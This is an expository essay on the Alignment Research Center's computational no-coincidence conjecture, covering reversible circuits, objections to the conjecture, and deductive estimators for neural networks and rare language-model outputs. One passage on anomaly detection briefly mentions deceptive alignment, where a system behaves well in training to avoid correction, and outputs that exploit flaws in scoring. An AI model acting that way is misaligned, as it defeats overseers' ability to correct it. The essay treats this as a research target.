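Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks why mathematicians are so sure of some unproved statements, such as that π is a normal number, meaning that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence. Nobody has even ruled out that all the digits from some point on are 0s and 1s. Gowers bases his confidence on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, which says that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence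 has a reason.

A lasting bias in the digits of π would be an outrageous coincidence, so it would need a reason. Almost all the reasons Gowers can imagine would produce a bias within the first million digits, and the 62.8 trillion digits computed so far show none. On his account, "π is almost certainly normal" is a judgement that no reason for a bias exists.

The principle differs from induction. If 11% of the first million digits had been 3s, we would expect by induction that the excess would continue. The principle would imply only that there is a reason for the excess, which might or might not apply to later digits.

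A reason need not be a proof. Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave remainder 1. As the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* points out, mathematicians understand informally why this happens, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Reasons can also be obscure. The number e^(π√163) is

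262537412640768743.99999999999925…,

which is less than a million-millionth away from an integer. Anyone who didn't know the number theory behind it would sensibly have bet against this. But the number equals a series whose first two terms are 640320³ and 744 and whose other terms are all tiny.

Gowers applies the principle only to sufficiently natural statements, because one can always tailor an unnatural statement to fit the facts. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on iterated expectations, would rather count the bits needed to specify a statement than rely on mathematicians' sense of what is natural. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is too improbable to result from choosing among the available statements.

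### The conjecture for circuits

A footnote in Neyman's thesis raises the simplest case of a surprising circuit, one that outputs 1 on every input. ARC first conjectured that some polynomial-time verifier accepts every such circuit when given a suitable short advice string, but accepts almost no random circuits whatever the advice. The conjecture turned out to be uninteresting for two reasons. First, the verifier could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs. Second, under some of the most natural ways of generating random circuits, most circuits are constant, so always outputting 1 is not surprising. Once two inputs produce the same values throughout a layer of gates, they produce the same values in every later layer, and in a deep circuit this eventually happens to nearly all inputs.

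ARC then considered circuits that take 2n input bits, produce n output bits and never output all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, because even a typical function outputs all zeros too rarely for a sample to include it. However, these circuits still map some different inputs to the same value.

Reversible circuits solve this problem. Each gate has as many output bits as input bits and maps different inputs to different outputs, so the whole circuit permutes its possible inputs. Complexity theorists conjecture that no efficient test can distinguish a sufficiently deep random reversible circuit from a random permutation.

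In the published version, C is a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes C and an advice string w, such that

- for every C with property P, there is a w of length polynomial in the size of C with V(C, w) = 1,
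- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such w.

A single V must work for all circuits, while w can vary with the circuit. ARC's suggested random circuit has n² layers of n gates. Each gate takes three bits and applies one of the 8! = 40,320 permutations of the eight possible triples, chosen uniformly. The wiring between layers is also random.

P is a statement about an acceptance probability. Fix the last n inputs of C to 0 and add gates that check whether the last n outputs are all 0. The result is an ordinary boolean circuit D with 2n inputs, and C has property P exactly when p(D) = 0. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of 2^-n for p(D), which would mean about 2^n accepted inputs. The probability that there are none is roughly

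(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 20, this is about 10^-455,000. There are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of ARC's kind with n = 20, so by this estimate none of them should have property P. But some do. For example, if one layer negates every bit and the other layers change nothing, an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. That circuit has an obvious reason for having P, and the conjecture amounts to saying that every other circuit with P has some reason too.

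The conjecture covers circuits of any length, and P should hold by chance for some extremely long ones. Such circuits are only likely to exist when the number of gates is close to 2^n. At that size, V has enough time to try all 2^(2n) relevant inputs, because its time limit grows with the size of the circuit.

The choice of random gates also matters. A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* observed that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1, maps an all-zeros input to an all-zeros output. No such circuit has property P, so a V that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture. ARC avoids this problem by using random permutations.

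### Less than a proof system

A circuit without property P has a short certificate of that fact, namely an input that ends in n zeros and whose output does too. This puts the question whether P holds in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. The question is also coNP-hard. To see why, take any boolean circuit B with n inputs and build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves them all unchanged if B accepts x, and negates every bit of z otherwise. If z is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly when B accepts x. The reversible circuit therefore has property P exactly when B accepts nothing. (ARC's post prints "satisfiable" where the construction requires "unsatisfiable".)

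For the running example F, each block has four bits. F accepts 1001, so the reversible circuit maps 1001 0000 0000 to itself and therefore does not have property P.

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, whatever the advice, it would be a proof system for P, with w as the proof. Such a V exists only if NP = coNP, which ARC, like most complexity theorists, does not believe. The conjecture instead allows V to be wrong about 1% of random circuits. Read literally, the 99% is a share of all random circuits, including those with property P, which V has to accept. Hilton agrees that counting only circuits without the property would be more natural. The two readings are equivalent if P is rare enough, and if it weren't rare, he says, ARC would have to abandon the conjecture anyway.

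The permitted errors make V's task very different from checking proofs. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits with no visible pattern. The scrambled part has 2^n inputs that end in n zeros, and each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^-n. The chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has property P, and nothing visible distinguishes these circuits from the rest. V should therefore accept once it is shown that the first n bits are unchanged, although it will be wrong on about 63% of these circuits. This does not violate the conjecture, because almost no random circuit leaves n of its bits unchanged.

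But V could use the same freedom without explaining anything, for example by accepting every circuit in which the proportions of the different gates look unusual. The Alignment Research Center concedes that there might be no natural way to interpret the advice as an account of the circuit's structure, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. So a proof of the conjecture would not by itself provide a language for deductive arguments, although a V that checked its advice as an explanation of the circuit would be a large step towards one.

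### Grounds for belief

Most of the support comes from the counting argument and mathematicians' experience that outrageous coincidences tend to have explanations. That experience is a biased sample, since mathematicians mostly study statements they find interesting and remember the coincidences they explained.

Small circuits provide some direct evidence. Neyman reports that ARC randomly sampled small reversible circuits with property P, and that each had an obvious structure that made the property hold. He acknowledges that this leaves the question open for large circuits.

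ARC also proved a version of the principle for graphs. Suppose a graph has three groups of n vertices, and each pair of vertices from different groups is joined with probability about 1/√n. It has about n^1.5 triangles on average, with a standard deviation of about n^0.75. If the number of triangles followed a normal distribution, more than n^(1.75 + ε) triangles, for some fixed ε > 0, would be so improbable that none of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs should have that many. Some graphs do, for instance because they contain a small block in which every two vertices from different groups are joined. A block with n^0.6 vertices from each group has n^1.8 triangles by itself.

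ARC showed that every graph with that many triangles has advice that a linear-time verifier V accepts, with length at most a constant times the graph's number of edges. It also showed that the chance that a random graph has any such advice tends to 0. V has to run in linear time here because a polynomial-time algorithm could count the triangles. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be a real test, so it moved on to circuits.

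### Grounds for doubt

ARC says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. A critic in the discussion of the post objected that Gödel's work implies some true statements have only absurdly long proofs. ARC replied that a reason need not be a proof. The critic answered that any formal system of heuristic arguments would have similar blind spots, and, following Stephen Wolfram, that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. For example, if an arbitrarily chosen cellular automaton is still running after 15,000 steps, there may be no further explanation.

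Hilton's bit-counting answers the automaton example, because a single arbitrary automaton that keeps running is not very improbable. The Gödelian objection is better, but it counts more against Gowers's informal principle than against the conjecture. A circuit that accepts x only if x encodes a proof of a contradiction in standard mathematics presumably never accepts, and there may be no short proof of that. V can accept without such a proof, because the advice can point out that the circuit is a proof checker, and very few random circuits are.

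Long proofs of unsurprising facts are also consistent with the claim that surprising circuits always have short explanations. *refuting NCP*, a set of informal notes on an unsuccessful search for a counterexample, considers random 3CNFs with many clauses. With n variables and ten clauses per variable, the expected number of accepted inputs is (2 × (7/8)^10)^n, or about 0.53^n, so almost every such formula accepts no inputs. Proving that a particular formula accepts none usually takes exponentially many steps in some standard proof systems, but the presumption of independence predicts this outcome, so it needs no special explanation.

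Cryptography poses a harder problem because it can make a structured circuit look random. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, an essay by a former ARC intern, notes that a circuit can have a surprising property for a reason that nobody can check, or even guess, without a secret key. The author, who once rejected ARC's whole approach, predicts that any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle will turn out to be false or unprovable, but now finds a limited version worth pursuing.

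*Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) describes one proposal, by Canetti, Chamon, Mucciolo and Ruckenstein, for disguising reversible circuits. It replaces each gate with a longer circuit that has the same effect, using random-looking circuits that together do nothing, and then scrambles the boundaries between neighbouring pieces. Its security depends on the unproved assumption that, roughly, if one splits a circuit in two and inserts a long random circuit followed by its inverse, no efficient algorithm can tell the separately scrambled halves from a scrambled version of the whole.

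Even a perfect disguise of this kind would not refute the conjecture, because the advice can consist of the original circuit, the random choices used to disguise it, and the reason the original has property P. V then repeats the disguising procedure, confirms that it produces C, and checks the reason.

This reply applies only to circuits that someone designed or disguised. The conjecture covers every circuit with property P, and for the others its only support is the estimate that a circuit is too unlikely to have P by luck. That estimate treats a circuit as a random permutation, but every circuit with property P violates this assumption in some way. I think this gap is the weakest point in the case for the conjecture, but it isn't evidence that unexplained circuits exist.

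### Hard to prove and hard to refute

ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. ARC still hopes to find a particular V that probably works.

Refuting the conjecture would be just as remarkable, because it would prove that NP ≠ coNP and hence that P ≠ NP. If NP = coNP, there is a V that makes no mistakes. A commenter on ARC's post argued that nobody could ever prove a counterexample, because it would have to be an infinite family of circuits, and a proof that they all have property P would itself serve as short advice for each of them. Neyman replied that this rules out only constructive refutations. Someone might still prove that every V fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit.

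*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) examines whether the conjecture's 99% figure matters. Suppose V meets the conjecture, and call a circuit a false positive if it lacks property P but V accepts it with some advice. That advice and an input showing that the circuit lacks P together form a short certificate that it is a false positive. Lacking P is NP-complete, so there is therefore an efficient translation f that turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false positive. A stricter verifier requires advice that V accepts for both C and f(C). If C has P, so does f(C), and such advice exists for both. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks P, and there may be no advice for it that V accepts.

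The post assumes that each round of this procedure eliminates at least a fixed fraction δ of the remaining false positives. After m rounds, at most 0.01·(1 − δ)^m of the random circuits without P are still false positives. With δ = 1/2, seven rounds reduce 1% to less than 0.01%. But if the translation squares the size of a circuit, each round squares the bounds on V's running time and the length of the advice, so seven rounds raise them to the 128th power. Because of this growth, the procedure can't reach zero errors in polynomial time. If it could, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

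The assumption about δ is unproved and could fail if f tends to turn false positives into other false positives. The post's author considers it reasonable. Under this assumption, the original conjecture would imply something stronger, so the author trusts the conjecture less and is inclined to think it false.

### Whether anyone could find the explanation

The conjecture concerns only the existence of the advice w. Suppose it is true, and suppose someone can disguise circuits with property P so well that no efficient algorithm can tell them from random ones. Then the disguised circuits have short, easily checked explanations that no efficient algorithm can find. If an efficient algorithm could find them, we could run it on any circuit and check the result with V. The check would succeed on the disguised circuits and fail on at least 99% of random ones, which would tell the two apart.

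In *Circuit Conspiracies*, a talk on quantum computing, Scott Aaronson (2024) raised a related question in which the computer gets no advice. Some quantum circuits almost always give one particular output. He asked whether an ordinary computer can easily distinguish most of these from random quantum circuits, given only their descriptions. He connected the question to an open problem of Christiano's. A positive answer would show that a computer can distinguish these circuits without advice, not merely that useful advice exists. However, it would cover only most of them, whereas ARC's conjecture covers every circuit with property P.

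In another version of his principle, Gowers says that, on average, the greater the coincidence, the easier it is to find an explanation. He uses this to argue that if π had only finitely many 7s, someone would probably have discovered why. A well-disguised circuit is an extreme coincidence with an explanation that nobody can find, but it is hardly the kind of natural object he has in mind. Finding explanations is not straightforward even in ordinary mathematics. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) contrasts Gowers's account of mathematical practice with theorems from complexity theory about deduction, and argues that these theorems make the usual picture of how mathematicians work look unreasonable.

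ARC's plans require that short explanations exist and that they can be found. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, written by a researcher who left ARC in January 2025, ARC's members believed that an explanation in the right language would be neither much longer nor much harder to find than the statement it explains. Neyman's conjecture supports only the claim about length. He thinks the advice could probably be almost as short as the circuit's description, but this doesn't limit the time needed to find it. The former researcher finds ARC's principle dubious even for mathematics, though "somewhat plausibly true", and considers developing a formal language for all heuristic arguments a frighteningly large task.

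In 2026 an ARC researcher replied to that critique by proposing to replace the single estimator with a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation allowed and π is again an argument. If X is a random quantity, the estimate should be accurate without an argument. If X comes from a structured object, π should explain that structure once, in about as many parameters as the object has, and the same π should then work for any typical question about the object. A question that takes n bits to specify may need another n bits of advice, because ten bits of choice, for example, can produce a one-in-a-thousand coincidence. π no longer has to cover details too unimportant to explain, because the estimator handles them with more computation.

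This version no longer requires a separate reason for each surprising fact, but someone still has to find π. For a finished circuit, that can require undoing obfuscation. For a neural network, ARC hopes to avoid this problem by learning the explanation while the network trains.

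## Trying deductive estimates on neural networks

A neural network, like a boolean circuit, is a fixed sequence of simple operations, and anyone who has its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) can inspect every step. Training might also supply the arguments. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the network's average error, and ARC hopes the same process can produce an explanation of the network along with the weights.

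ARC proposes to fit the parameters of a general form of explanation while the network trains, so that the explanation also reflects how training selected the weights. Gradient descent would minimise the total surprise in bits, which is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise of the network's behaviour given the explanation.

For the eight-input circuit whose two halves always give opposite outputs, the total is 256 bits without an explanation, since each of the 256 outputs could have been 0 or 1. Stating that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit and reduces the total to 107.25. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits and barely lowers the total, to 107.17. Describing the pattern of ANDs and ORs takes 7 more bits but makes the output certain, so the total falls to 23.

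### Outputs produced for the wrong reason

One proposed use of such explanations is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means recognising when a network produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. Neyman illustrates it with a circuit C that accepts three numbers a, b and c if max(a, b) = max(b, c). This usually happens because b is the largest, which makes both maxima equal to b, but it can also happen because a = c. If the numbers have two bits each, C accepts 36 of the 64 possible inputs. In 30 of them, b is at least as large as a and c, and in the other 6, a and c are equal and larger than b.

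Suppose Π contains only the argument about b being the largest. An ideal estimator would then give a high value to the input (1, 3, 2) and a low value to (3, 1, 3), although C accepts both. The gap between the low estimate and the actual output would show that C accepted (3, 1, 3) for a reason Π does not cover. An estimator that ran C on each input would return 1 for both, so its estimates would not distinguish the two cases.

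The linear-programming estimator G_lin can do a crude version of this. Given proofs that p(C) = 9/16 and that C always accepts when b = 3, it assigns 1 to every input with b = 3 and 5/12 to all the others, including (3, 1, 3). But it also assigns 5/12 to (1, 2, 0), which C accepts for the usual reason. Nobody has shown that any known estimator can make the distinction in general.

For a neural network, the anomaly might be an answer that scores well because it exploits a flaw in the scoring. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, says that a working method would solve both this problem and deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in training only to avoid correction. But the researcher can't explain how such a method would work, and writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical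 conjecture. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it studies why networks perform well.

### Propagating a simple model through the layers

Gabriel Wu's Harvard bachelor's thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), studies deduction-projection estimators, which track how a network processes its activations, the numbers it computes in each layer. Such an estimator describes the inputs by a distribution from some simple class. At each layer, it works out how the layer changes the distribution, then replaces the result with the best-fitting member of the class. Covariance propagation is the case where the class consists of Gaussian distributions.

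The replacement can cause errors even in a tiny network. A ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If its input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. A Gaussian with that mean and variance is negative about a quarter of the time, but a ReLU's output never is. Applying a second ReLU directly to the first therefore leaves the true mean at 0.399, while the estimated mean rises to 0.485. In a wide network, each neuron usually adds up the outputs of many others before the next ReLU, and such sums tend to be closer to Gaussian.

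Wu also used these estimators to train small classifiers on an algorithmic task. Classifiers are usually trained on cross-entropy, which penalises giving the correct answer a low probability. Gradient descent can't train on accuracy over a batch of examples, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes none of the answers, but an estimate of accuracy over a whole distribution can change smoothly with the weights. Wu found the estimators often did better than cross-entropy because they gave a stronger signal towards higher accuracy. This is encouraging evidence, but only for small networks and a task whose inputs are easy to describe mathematically.

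Wu also estimated the accuracy of a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) that Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others had trained on an algorithmic task. They had proved lower bounds on its accuracy, and ARC reports that Wu's estimates were much closer to the true value than these bounds. A proof has to allow for the worst case of every interaction between parts of the network, even those that hardly matter, while an estimate can approximate their effects.

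### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a related method on events too rare to estimate by ordinary sampling. They used transformers with one, two and four layers. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each model outputs the token with the highest score, or logit, from a vocabulary of 48,262. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token on random inputs. The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, pieces of Python code and English words, and each distribution drew its tokens independently.

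To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then usually picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method could run the model only about 2^16 (65,536) times, so the target would usually not appear at all in plain sampling.

Their main method based on presumed independence, quadratic logit decomposition, has five steps:

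1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the 512 activations just before the final layer.
2. Rescale these vectors of activations so that they have variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between perpendicular directions. This is called whitening.
3. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space that makes the model output the target token.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
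5. Treat the two parts as independent. Combine every first part with every remainder, and return the fraction of the 2^32 combinations that produce the target.

The last step doesn't require going through all the combinations. For any given remainder, the first parts that produce the target form a single interval, so they are quick to count once all the first parts are sorted.

If the two parts are independent and contribute equally, the method needs about 1/√p samples to detect an event of probability p. For p = 10^-8, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If the output depends on only one of the parts, the method saves no samples.

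Wu and Hilton compared this with a simpler method, which fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. They call both methods activation extrapolation. They also tried two forms of importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target more common and then weights each input to correct for the change. One form chooses each token independently, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs and can find combinations of tokens that together make the target more likely.

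For a true probability p and an estimate g, the score was the loss

p/g − ln(p/g) − 1.

This is 0 for an exact estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. Before scoring an estimate, Wu and Hilton adjusted it with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens, which also dealt with estimates of 0. The best constant estimate represents plain sampling. The average losses over the eight distributions were:

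| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Activation extrapolation beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did best on every model. The decomposition's advantage over the constant shrank from 0.79 on the smallest model to 0.46 on the largest. Extra samples helped it only up to a point, and it still did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute its weakness to the presumption of independence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds a likely reason. Whitening removes correlation but not dependence, and language models' activations often include extreme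 values, which lead the method to overestimate rare events.

This was a limited test of deductive estimation, because the decomposition uses the activations from real runs and presumes independence only at the end. It does not trace how the earlier layers produced those activations.

Importance sampling has a different weakness, since it has to find inputs that produce the target. For the rarest targets, it often finds none and returns 0, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, where the search is hopeless but presuming independence still gives an estimate. They also want to train models to make dangerous outputs less likely. With importance sampling, this would mean the familiar method of finding bad inputs and training on them, whereas activation extrapolation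 could work without finding any.

### A standard for estimators

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more definite goal, which its *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Suppose we run a network on 1/ε² random inputs and average the outputs. The expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. According to this principle, every type of network has a deductive estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights.

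As stated, the principle allows the explanation to contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context. Another version of the principle requires an algorithm that finds the explanation by following the training process, in time proportional to the training time.

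An example shows why an estimator might do as well as sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits accepts 49% of its inputs, although presumed independence suggests 50%. Detecting the difference would take about 10,000 samples. Suppose also that the output depends only on the first ten bits, and that the 49% arises by chance from the outputs for their 1,024 possible settings. An estimator given this fact can check all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512, it can count each of the rest as 1/2. Its expected squared error is then about 1/8192, compared with 1/2048 for 512 random samples.

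The principle is not fully formal, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no definition of a "deductive" estimator, which it now calls "mechanistic". The principle must require the estimator to be deductive, since sampling would otherwise satisfy it. ARC's working rule is that an estimator must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles the behaviour it has examined.

The first problem ARC reported solving was to estimate how often a random vector satisfies k randomly chosen conditions, each requiring a weighted sum of its coordinates to be non-negative. The estimator starts with the constant polynomial 1. For each condition, it multiplies the polynomial by a function that is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, then replaces the product with its best low-degree polynomial approximation. The estimate is the average of the final polynomial. ARC extended the approach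 to estimating the acceptance probabilities of formulas like 3CNFs with randomly chosen literals. It reported that the original algorithm was competitive with sampling in theory and in practice, but had not yet published the details.

### Wide networks with random weights

Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) met the standard for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP alternates between multiplying its activations by a weight matrix and applying an activation function to each neuron. In the paper, every layer has n neurons, and the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The estimator takes the weights of one such network and estimates its average output over Gaussian inputs without running the network on any of them.

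The method, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants up to some order K. Matrix multiplication changes the cumulants by an exact rule. The estimator approximates an activation function by expanding it in Hermite polynomials and dropping the higher terms. Hermite polynomials give the best low-degree approximations for a Gaussian input.

A naive version of this leaves an error that does not shrink as the network gets wider. The dropped terms involve powers of the covariances between neurons. For two different neurons, the covariance is typically about 1/√n, so its higher powers soon become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as n grows. Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, by expanding powers of the activation function. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises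 part of the next order.

They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the estimator reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², which is n times as long. The proof requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n² and averages the error over random weights. It guarantees an advantage only for sufficiently wide networks and gives no bound on how wide they must be.

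Wu and colleagues also measured the error on ReLU networks, which the proof does not cover. They tested networks up to 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion samples to determine the true averages. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, their error was about 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

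The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU of a four-layer network with a test of whether its input exceeded 3. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take, the estimator had a relative error below 30% for probabilities near 1 in 570,000. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were almost 100 times smaller.

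These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer than sampling on a real computer, because nobody has seriously optimised the code. Depth is a more basic limit. Even for random weights, Wu and colleagues don't know how to match sampling as the number of layers grows, or as the required error shrinks in a narrow network. AIcrowd, which runs a public contest with ARC to improve on ARC's methods, says these methods break down in deeper networks.

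### Networks after training

Wide networks with random weights are the easy case because their high-order cumulants are small. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all. The Alignment Research Center suspects that an estimator would need advice about which ones to track, and that this advice would need updating at each training step. It would resemble the lists of cumulants that served as deductive arguments in 2022.

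In a simple test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train an MLP of width 8 to imitate a random MLP of width 16. They applied gradient descent to an estimate of the difference between the two. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. They suggest the estimates may become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes attempts at deductive estimation on very small, already trained networks. Each network reads a sequence of numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second largest.

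- With 10 parameters and two numbers to read, the network is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. The score that decides its answer is made up of a few linear pieces, and checking them by hand gives nearly the same error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.
- With 32 parameters and three numbers, the network is right 98.5% of the time. An analysis that exploits approximate symmetries roughly matches sampling.
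- With 432 parameters and ten numbers, the network is right 95.3% of the time, and ARC has no estimate that competes with sampling. Researchers worked out what several neurons do. For example, one approximately tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. They even used these ideas to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they could not turn their partial understanding into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

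The Alignment Research Center has also worked on larger networks in which training changes only the last layer of weights. In 2025 it reported substantial progress for networks whose single hidden layer is very wide, but no complete solution.

Nobody can write down the distribution of what people type into real language models, so the Alignment Research Center's researcher would estimate it from samples while still analysing the network deductively. He treats the two differently because training may have selected the network's weights to look good to us, but nothing has selected the data to mislead anyone.

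ARC would still have to recognise the structure that training adds and express it in a form an estimator can use. The same researcher writes that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".
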